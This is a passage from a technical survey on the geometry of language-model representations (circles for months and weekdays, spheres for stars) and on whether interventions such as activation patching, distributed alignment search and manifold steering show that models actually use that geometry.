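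This analysis was applied to the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. The moves are transposition, which shifts every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. This symmetry reduces the association matrix's free entries from 300 to 19 and still explains 82% of its variation. The chord positions it predicts have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual embeddings, and the plane with the most variance contains the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

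Their third case concerns large language models. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere that matches their positions in the night sky. If the relation between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts both the sphere and a series of finer wave patterns over it, called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations for 188 objects and found the harmonics in the predicted order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, positions on the basic sphere had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the objects.

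The evidence for where this sphere comes from is weaker than the evidence for the months. The researchers measured the symmetry in the language model's activations, not in its training text. Harmonics follow mathematically if similarity between activations depends only on angle, so the test shows that the activations have the symmetry but not where it came from. The researchers also looked for the symmetry in 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the association between objects correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between them. In these four, the average similarity to the true sphere was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. But the basic sphere would produce exactly such a matrix of cosines, so choosing books this way guarantees some of the agreement. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover word embeddings and that applying them to activations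 depends on an empirical premise.

### What a predicted shape leaves open

None of these derivations involves an operation that a model performs on months, chords or stars. A word embedding model produces the circle of months even though it has no layers in which to add months. We should therefore expect a language model to have the circle whether or not it adds months by rotating it, so finding the circle is little evidence about whether it does. Karkada and colleagues suggest dividing interpretability into two related programmes, one to predict how training produces geometry and one to describe how the parts of a model use it.

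A task can also produce circles. When Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition, the result depended on how they split numbers into tokens. When numbers were spread over several tokens, each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, so the model had to solve a cyclic problem, and circular representations emerged. When each number was a single token, several strategies could work, and whether the embeddings became periodic varied with the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Circles can therefore arise in at least two ways, and their shape alone is not enough to tell which one produced them.

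The theory also predicts only where words sit, not whether the points between them represent anything. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced the predicted loop. But the points between weekdays may represent nothing. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" fell part of the way from Monday to Tuesday, which suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that give a clock time and a day. The time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

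Changing the position on the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". An equally large change in a direction off the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text formed seven clusters with little between them. This is good evidence that the weekday circle in this model consists of seven separate states. The circulant argument fits that equally well, since it needs only seven points.

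### One function with many geometries

The circle is also less firmly fixed than the seasons example suggests. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Its predictions depend only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. If we stretch all the word vectors along one direction and shrink the context vectors along it by the same factor, every prediction stays the same, but the circle becomes an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues obtain a definite circle by assuming that the two sets of vectors start training in balance, which gradient descent then preserves.

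Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the consequences of this freedom for a two-layer linear network,

y = W2 W1 x

whose hidden activations are h = W1 x. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W1 by A W1 and W2 by W2 A⁻¹. The product is still W2 W1, so the function is unchanged, but the hidden activations become Ah. Unless A is a rotation or reflection, this changes the distances and angles between them. Conversely, changing W2 alone gives the network a different function and leaves every hidden activation where it was. Geometry and function can therefore each vary without the other, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

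Let the inputs be winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a matrix.

| Network | W1 | W2 | Hidden activations for winter and spring | Output for winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next season | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (0, −1; 1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1), on a circle | (0, 1), spring |
| Next season, stretched | (3, 0; 0, 1) | (0, −1; 1/3, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 1), on an ellipse | (0, 1), spring |
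| Opposite season | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (−1, 0; 0, −1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1), on a circle | (−1, 0), summer |

The two "next season" networks give the same output for every input, even though one has a circle and the other an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. The first and third networks have identical circles but compute different things.

With two hidden units, an invertible A can only rotate, reflect, stretch or shear, so the seasons always form some kind of loop. Larger networks have more freedom, partly because the hidden layer can carry information that the output weights cancel or ignore. In a network that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the items' hidden activations form the outline of an elephant without reducing accuracy.

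This is a problem for standard ways of comparing networks. In one simulation, the researchers let networks drift at random among weights that all solve the task perfectly. How well one network's hidden activations predicted another's depended mainly on what type of solution each had drifted through, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start of a drift soon became inaccurate, although the network's outputs had not changed.

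### Which kinds of robustness restore the link

Real networks rarely look like elephants inside, so Braun and colleagues asked what might rule such solutions out. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. For random input noise with variance σ², the expected loss is

(σ²/2) ‖W2 W1‖² + a constant

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Only the product W2 W1 appears, so A cancels and the geometry remains free.

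Noise in the weights has a different effect. If we scale the noise in the two layers suitably, the expected loss rises with

‖H‖² + ‖W2‖²

where H contains the hidden activations for all training inputs. Large activations amplify errors in W2, and large output weights amplify errors in W1. Here A does not cancel. For the first network in the table, the sum is 4 + 2 = 6, and for its stretched version it is 20 + 1.1 = 21.1. The lowest value that any version of the function can reach is about 5.66, and it requires the seasons to lie on a circle with a radius of 0.84. In general, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same geometry up to rotation and reflection, and that the training data determine it.

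This restores the link only from function to geometry. The "opposite season" network also has a sum of 6, and its most robust version uses the same circle with a radius of 0.84. For a given set of inputs, the optimal geometry depends on the target outputs only through the dot products between them, which do not change when all the targets are rotated together. Even if we knew that a network was as robust to weight noise as possible, we could not tell from its circle whether it computes the next season or the opposite one.

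### Nonlinear networks

The exchange of A and A⁻¹ generally fails when a nonlinear function sits between the two weight matrices. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied what freedom is left in a network with one nonlinear hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

where σ is the nonlinear function and a_j holds the output weights of neuron j. They considered a broad class of changes to the weights that leave the output exactly the same for every input, and proved that these changes affect the hidden activations through combinations of three operations and their inverses:

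- Addition introduces neurons whose output weights are zero or whose contributions cancel.
- Duplication replaces a neuron with copies that share its output weights.
- Scaling multiplies a neuron's activations by a constant and divides its output weights by the same constant, which works for ReLU neurons if the constant is positive.

The matrix of dot products between hidden activations then splits into two parts. One comes from essential features, which every version of the network within this class must represent in some form, and the other comes from auxiliary features, which have no net effect on the output. In a ReLU network, scaling can give any feature any positive weight in the matrix. A few neurons with large activations and no output weights could therefore dominate the measured geometry.

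The paper illustrates this with networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Training two-neuron ReLU networks produced six solutions in two families with almost uncorrelated geometries. The researchers then added a neuron with no output weights to a solution from one family, duplicated that neuron, and enlarged both copies. This moved the geometry towards that of the other family without changing the function.

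The range of possible geometries grows with the number of neurons, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the P inputs used to measure the geometry are affinely independent (for example, no three lie on a line), a wide enough network can compute the function with a geometry that correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference geometry. The theorem guarantees this for networks with P(P−1)/2 − 1 more neurons than are needed to compute the function, which is 44 extra neurons for ten inputs and 499,499 for a thousand. Fewer neurons may be enough, and partial dissociation between geometry and function takes far fewer, but the guarantee covers layers of realistic width only when the set of inputs is small.

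Small weights again restrict the geometry. Under conditions the paper states, the version of a ReLU network with the smallest total squared weights has no auxiliary features and weights each essential feature by its contribution to the output. If the essential features are also independent in a certain sense, the geometry is unique and does not depend on the network's width. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions.

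Braun and colleagues had already shown by experiment that activations can vary much more under a less strict requirement. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image.

### How far this carries over to large models

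Half of the double dissociation, that the same geometry can support different computations, holds for every transformer and needs no further theorem. The activations at a given layer and position do not depend on the weights of later layers. We could replace all the weights after layer 10 so that the model did something else with the layer 10 helix for numbers, and the helix would not change. No analysis of the layer 10 activations alone could detect the replacement.

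The other half, that one function can have many geometries, applies less uniformly. It holds exactly inside an attention head because nothing nonlinear happens between the matrix that determines what the head copies and the matrix that writes the result, so an invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing the head's output. However, most reported manifolds are in the residual stream. There, every later component that reads the stream would have to compensate for the change, and layer normalisation prevents most stretching and shearing from cancelling exactly.

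Theiss and colleagues proved their theorems for a single hidden layer, which resembles the MLP neurons at one layer of a transformer. The theorems do not cover the gated neurons in Llama models, or changes in one layer that another layer undoes. Theiss and colleagues do not claim to have found every change that preserves the function, but any others would only widen the range of possible geometries.

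For the final layer, a theorem points in the opposite direction. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theorem, which applies to models that turn dot products into output probabilities, as language models do. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their final vectors use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map takes one model's final activations to the other's. A circle in one model would be a circle or an ellipse in the other.

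The theorem requires two models' output probabilities to agree exactly, which never happens when models are trained separately. Nielsen and colleagues proved that near agreement does not guarantee similar representations. A model's output vectors, one for each possible token, can be so long that nearly all the probability goes to the token whose vector is best aligned with the activation. The arrangement of the other output vectors then has little effect on the probabilities, so two models can arrange their clusters of activations differently and still give almost identical probabilities. They found a similar effect in image classifiers, some of which had similar accuracy but dissimilar representations.

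In their experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. This is compatible with the finding that width increases the range of possible geometries, because training does not sample that range evenly. Weight decay pushes networks towards small weights, and Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may do something similar without an explicit penalty. Large language models are not exact minimum-norm solutions, however, so the uniqueness theorems give a reason to expect orderly geometry but do not guarantee it. All eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed had linearly separable classes for the last digit, which suggests that the tendency towards orderly geometry is strong.

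This agreement in geometry does not show that the models also compute in the same way. Shared text statistics are a simpler explanation for it, and they do not constrain what later layers do. One argument that the models do compute alike is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so capable models must converge. Theiss and colleagues reply that this need not hold if networks grow along with their tasks, because the extra neurons add freedom as fast as the task removes it.

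Geometry can determine part of a computation when researchers fix in advance the weights that read it, as they did in the running-maximum model. There, the arrangement of the embeddings determined which number received the most attention. A language model instead learns its query and key matrices along with its other parameters, and the same arrangement of embeddings is compatible with many attention patterns.

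## Testing by intervention whether a model uses what can be decoded

The geometry of a representation does not determine how the model uses it later, so researchers intervene by changing an activation during a forward pass. They then check whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the encoded variable.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

Ablation removes a variable. The researcher takes the directions that a probe relies on, writes them as the orthonormal columns of a matrix U, and replaces each activation h with

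h′ = h − UUᵀh

Ablation sets the activation to zero along the directions that encode the variable and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model uses the variable at that point, its performance should fall by more than it does when the researcher removes the same number of random directions. A fall is still hard to interpret. Zero may be a value that the model never produces along those directions, so later layers may fail because the activation is unusual rather than because they lack the variable.

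An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a more specific prediction. The researcher runs the model on an original input and on a counterfactual input, and stores the activations h_o and h_c. The model then processes the original input again, with part of its activation replaced:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The columns of R are orthonormal and span the subspace that supposedly holds the variable. Rᵀh_o and Rᵀh_c are the coordinates of the two activations in that subspace. The formula replaces the coordinates of h_o with those of h_c and leaves h_o unchanged in every direction perpendicular to the subspace. R has one column if the variable is encoded along a single direction and two if it is encoded on a circle. If the columns of R span the whole space, h equals h_c.

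In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input is four items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both the left pair and the right pair, or in neither. One algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

Suppose a network stores s = 1 if the left pair is equal and −1 if not, and t in the same way for the right pair, but spreads them over two hidden units:

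h = (s + t, s − t)

The network answers "yes" when the first unit is larger in absolute value than the second. In this example, the original input A A B C has s = 1 and t = −1, so h_o = (0, 2). The counterfactual input D E F F has s = −1 and t = 1, so h_c = (0, −2). The network answers "no" to both.

We next patch the left-pair variable, which lies along R = (1, 1)/√2. Its coordinate is 1.41 in the original activation and −1.41 in the counterfactual one, so the patch adds (−2, −2) and gives h = (−2, 0). The network now answers "yes". The algorithm predicts this answer because the left pair now counts as unequal and the right pair is still unequal. Copying the whole activation or either unit alone would have given "no", so of these patches only the one along R produces the predicted answer.

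### Learning the subspace and testing an algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns R. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables and the number of columns in R. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher computes what the algorithm would output if the variable took its value from the counterfactual input. Gradient descent then adjusts R until patches along it make the network produce those outputs, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many dimensions the variable needs. Researchers have since applied DAS to calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B and to number comparison in Qwen2.5-7B.

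The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Researchers measure it on pairs they did not use to train R.

A high IIA supports the algorithm as well as the location, because rival algorithms predict different results. Suppose a second algorithm stores the first item and compares it with the others later, and we patch from D D E F into A A B C. If the patched variable is "the left pair is equal", its value doesn't change, and the answer stays "no". If it is the first item, the left pair becomes D A, which is unequal like the right pair, so the answer should become "yes".

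The theory behind this reasoning is causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables and preserves the effects of interventions. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that meeting this condition does not determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own part of the network. In DAS, these parts are perpendicular subspaces.

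In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiments on three-layer networks that solved the task almost perfectly. With DAS's rotations, IIA for the algorithm with two equalities dropped substantially in the third layer. The algorithm that stores the first item scored about 50% throughout, no better than guessing "yes" or "no".

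### A variable that the output hardly needs

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for decodable variables that a model does not use. They trained small transformers on balanced strings of brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to know the top of the stack, which is the most recent bracket that is still open. Two other quantities describe the same structure. Depth is the number of open brackets, and distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree of nested pairs.

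The base models had two layers with one attention head each. They were 98.2% to 100% accurate on brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened. All three quantities could be decoded to some degree. The second layer's attention head placed at least 98% of its weight on the top of the stack, and a probe identified that bracket's type perfectly. Probe predictions correlated with true depth at 0.67 and with true distance at 0.35. The evidence that distance can be decoded is weak, because the probe's R² was −0.17, which means it did worse than always guessing the average.

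Ablating the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in four models trained on harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions also had no effect in the base model, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. When the researchers blocked the attention head from attending to the top of the stack, accuracy on the harder versions fell by 97 points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random position.

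They also patched activations from a correct run into a run where they had changed the type of the opening bracket. At the position that predicts the closing bracket, patches before the second layer's attention restored nothing, and patches after it restored the right answer every time. The informative result is the failure of the earlier patches. The perfect recovery is guaranteed, as they note, because everything computed at that position afterwards depends on the restored activation.

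These results show that the models depend on attending to the matching bracket. They are weaker evidence that the models never use depth or distance, because the ablated directions came from the end of the second layer, after the models had already attended to the bracket. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream also did far less damage than blocking attention, so part of the contrast comes from comparing two kinds of intervention.

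A further test suggests that the model uses the probe's directions earlier, in attention. When Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from the head's queries and keys, attention to the top of the stack fell by 78 to 89 points. Some of this drop may be general damage, because they removed at least 8 dimensions in a model of width 64, and removing 8 random dimensions from the residual stream had already lowered accuracy by 49 points. But they conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this geometry. The accuracy measure covers only closing brackets, so it does not test whether the models use depth for other predictions, such as whether the string may end.

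### Clear geometry in layers where interventions do little

The layer matters in larger models too. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) studied the numbers 4 to 20 in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Cacioli averaged each number's activations over several sentences and measured the distances between the averages. The distances grew with the difference between the numbers' logarithms, with an extra jump between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. Including this jump improved the fit at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. Including a jump at 15 did not improve the fit, and the jump at 100 was larger than the one at 10.

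Cacioli ran the causal test only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the task of picking the larger of two numbers. Cacioli trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, then added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer at a time. The test measured how much this changed the gap between the logits of the two answers, which is normally about 8.

| Layer | Change from the probe's direction | Change from random directions | Ratio |
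|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The geometry was almost at its clearest at layer 23, but intervening there had about a tenth of the effect of intervening at layer 5. Cacioli infers that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the layer where the computation happens.

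The table supports a milder conclusion, because the size of the added vector depended on each layer's probe and random directions also had less effect in later layers. Relative to random directions, the effect at layer 23 is about half the effect at layer 5. Adding a direction is also less informative than an interchange intervention, because it does not give one number the digit count of another, so we can't predict which answer the model should give. The experiment can therefore show that the model is sensitive to the direction, but not that it uses digit count to compare numbers.

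Intervening at a later layer may also have little effect because the model has already moved the information elsewhere. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on month arithmetic. Shifting the activation at the starting month's token changed the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, shifting the activation at the final token changed the answer instead. A variable can remain easy to decode at a token after the rest of the computation has stopped using it there.

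### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by succeeding where the model does not normally use the patched subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit carries x but is disconnected, so its value does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, with a value of 0 for every input. The model's output therefore depends only on the third unit.

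Suppose we now patch from x = 3 into x = 1 along R = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third unit. The coordinate is 0.71 for the original input and 2.12 for the counterfactual one, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1). The result is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patched output matches the counterfactual output for every pair of inputs, so IIA is perfect. The inputs differ in the first unit, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the second unit, which no input activates.

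A formula from Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, shows why this is likely in larger networks. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, replacing the whole activation changes the output by w · Δ. Patching along a single direction d of length one changes it by

(w · d)(d · Δ)

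If w and Δ are perpendicular, replacing the whole activation has no effect on the output. But replacing only its component along the direction halfway between them changes the output by half the product of their lengths. DAS trains R to change the output, so it tends to find such directions.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one name and stops just before the other, as in "John gave a drink to". The model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position holds the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in those neurons and in the residual stream after layer 8. Their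 main measure is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name, so a value above 100% means the preference reverses on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in those neurons, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
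| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The third row is the strongest evidence of an illusion. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the neurons' activity cannot reach the residual stream, because the output weights map them to zero. If the model itself uses the direction to carry the signal, removing the part that lies in those dimensions should change nothing, but most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream passed similar checks.

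Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The toy network partly supports the first objection. If we rotate its hidden units, the "illusory" direction can become the unit that carries x to the output, while the original third unit becomes a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as the MLP neurons and the residual stream.

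Makelov and colleagues doubt another possible defence, that the MLP neurons contain two real pathways for the signal which normally cancel each other. Their analysis predicts that similar directions exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. It is hard to see why training would produce so many pairs of cancelling pathways.

A simple safeguard is to compare a learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in fourteen models. Just before the output, replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Patches learned by DAS with its usual training loss had a larger effect, by a median factor of 1.64 to 3.00 depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect was typically within 3% of that target. The usual excess therefore comes mostly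 from the training objective.

In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend against treating a learned effect at such a site as evidence that the network uses it.

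The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails this test. The residual stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation, but the whole activation had a strong effect there too, and other checks supported the direction. A larger effect from the direction than from the whole activation is therefore a reason to distrust the size of the effect, but it does not by itself show that the direction is wrong.

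### Alignment maps that do the computing

DAS only rotates the activation before exchanging coordinates, but causal abstraction allows any invertible map φ. If the model might encode the variable nonlinearly, a researcher could apply a nonlinear φ to both activations, exchange some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back with φ⁻¹. But Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on φ, and under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves that task.

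The argument uses the freedom of the alignment map φ twice to show that the map can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. First, the argument assumes that no two inputs produce the same activation. The activation then determines the whole input, so φ can compute any variable of the algorithm and place the result in separate coordinates, even if the network never computes that variable. Second, the coordinates may form a combination after the exchange that corresponds to no real input, and φ⁻¹ can map this combination to an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. Such an activation exists because the argument also assumes that every output is reachable from every layer. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs are countable and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

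The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but training can find one in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the same name-completion task, using a small reversible neural network as φ. They reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. When they used a rotation instead of φ, IIA approached 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training.

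Restricting the map to rotations largely answers the triviality argument, because a rotation can only form weighted sums of the activation's entries and so cannot compute from four raw items whether two of them are equal. Testing on values not used in training is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map failed to generalise and IIA was low. A map that captured a real variable for sentence structure should have worked for any names.

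The assumption that variables are encoded in linear subspaces has to be tested empirically. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences does so. Linear subspaces can also contain curved manifolds. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so a patch with two columns in R can move a point from one position on the circle to another without a nonlinear map.

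Some problems remain even when the map is restricted to rotations. The dormant pathway in GPT-2 needed only a single direction. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes gave a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so a rotation may supply some of the ability it is meant to detect. In *Parasite Features* (2026), loosening the restriction slightly, by combining a rotation with a more general linear map, made spurious pathways easier to find, including one through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone, however, failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible maps, so a low IIA under rotation may mean either that the variable is absent or only that the map is too simple to find it.

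### Mediation without an operation

A patch that passes these checks is good evidence of mediation, meaning that some of the input's effect on the output goes through the patched subspace. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that such evidence covers the interventions and prompts tested. It does not show that the subspace is the only route, or that it will play the same role on other prompts.

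Mediation also doesn't show how the network computed the variable. The original DAS experiments included a network that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". DAS found a subspace that matched the yes-or-no entailment variable perfectly, but this subspace broke down into parts that encoded the identities of the words. The patches may therefore have transferred the word identities, and later layers may have computed the relation from them. The subspace for simple equality did not break down in this way, so it is better evidence that the network had already compared the items.

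The computation after the patched layer is equally uncertain. Interchange interventions can insert only values that the model produces for some other input, so they cannot rotate an activation by 10 degrees around the circle for the last digit. That test would distinguish a network that adds angles from one that uses a lookup table, since both can reach an IIA of 100%. To tell them apart, researchers need to steer the activation to points between the digits or trace the components that read the circle.

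## Steering a model along its manifolds

Researchers can steer an activation gradually from one value of a variable to another and record the model's output at each step. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used this method in Llama 3.1 8B to compare steering along a straight line with steering along the curve on which the model's own activations lie, using the same endpoints for both.

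### A curve in the activations and a curve in the outputs

The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with 49 prompts about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the final token in layer 28 of 32, then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday.

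The researchers projected the averages onto 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average. For weekdays and months, the curve is a closed loop, and they ordered the values by the angle of each average in the first two components. For letters and ages, the curve has two ends, and they supplied the order themselves.

They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each prompt, they collected the probability of every possible answer, with one more entry for all other tokens, and again averaged by correct answer. They then took the square root of each probability. Probabilities sum to one, so their square roots form a vector of length one, and every distribution becomes a point on a sphere. The distance between two distributions p and q is then

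d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. A spline through these points is the behaviour manifold. For weekdays it forms a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days next to it.

### Three comparisons between the curve and a straight line

Before intervening, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far apart pairs of points were along the activation curve and along the behaviour curve, and correlated the two sets of distances. They then repeated the calculation with straight-line distances between the activations.

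For steering, they replaced the final token's activation at 50 points along each route and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. If s is the function that turns a position u on the curve into an activation, the two routes from h_0 to h_1 are

straight line: (1 − t) h_0 + t h_1

curve: s((1 − t) u_0 + t u_1)

as t goes from 0 to 1. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines it jumped between values that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability in total than any single answer. To measure how natural the outputs were, they took the Bhattacharyya distance from each output p to the nearest distribution q on the behaviour curve,

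−log Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

and added up the 50 distances. They call the total the energy, and a low energy means that the outputs resemble those the model produces without intervention.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, which they call pullback. They chose 20 distributions along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. The search began on the straight line and did not use the activation curve as a target. They used R² to score how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, where 1 means the path lies on the curve.

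| Task | Distance correlation (curve / line) | Energy (curve / line) | R² (optimised path / line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Steering along the curve gave lower energy than steering along the straight line in all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the size of the effect varied between tasks. For weekdays, the straight line's energy was 0.019 per point, which corresponds to an overlap (Σ√(pq)) of about 98% with the nearest distribution on the behaviour curve. For ages, the overlap was about 76% when steering along the straight line and 90% along the curve.

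The energy measure also favours paths through neighbouring days partly because of how it is defined. The behaviour curve connects Monday's distribution to Tuesday's, so a blend of those two counts as natural and a blend of Monday's and Thursday's does not, even though the model may never produce either blend without intervention.

### A grid, a cylinder and a car

The model learned the order of weekdays from its training text, so Wurgaft and colleagues also tested an arrangement that it could learn only from its prompt. They assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words over the grid, and the model learned to predict words next to the current one on the grid. The researchers then fitted a curved sheet through the averages for the 25 nodes, using the known grid positions as coordinates. Distances along the sheet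 had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions horizontally across the grid and barely changed their vertical position, while steering along the other did the reverse. The researchers argue that training statistics cannot explain a geometry that the model forms for new meanings, and that the activation geometry constrains the outputs here. But the random walk could shape both the activations and the outputs, just as the training text could for weekdays. The steering results are therefore better evidence of control than the matching distances are.

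The other extension used a small recurrent network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The network's activations for the car's position lie on a curve that folds back, so the activations for the left wall and the goal on the right are close together. When the researchers steered along the curve from one position to another, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly uphill. When they steered in a straight line between the two positions, the car became blurred or its position became unclear, and then it jumped to the end.

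The frames are good evidence, but the numerical match for this network is weak evidence. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. However, the researchers computed the "behaviour" from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position. Both curves therefore come from the same activations, and the comparison doesn't use the network's image decoder.

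### The case for geometry as the object of control

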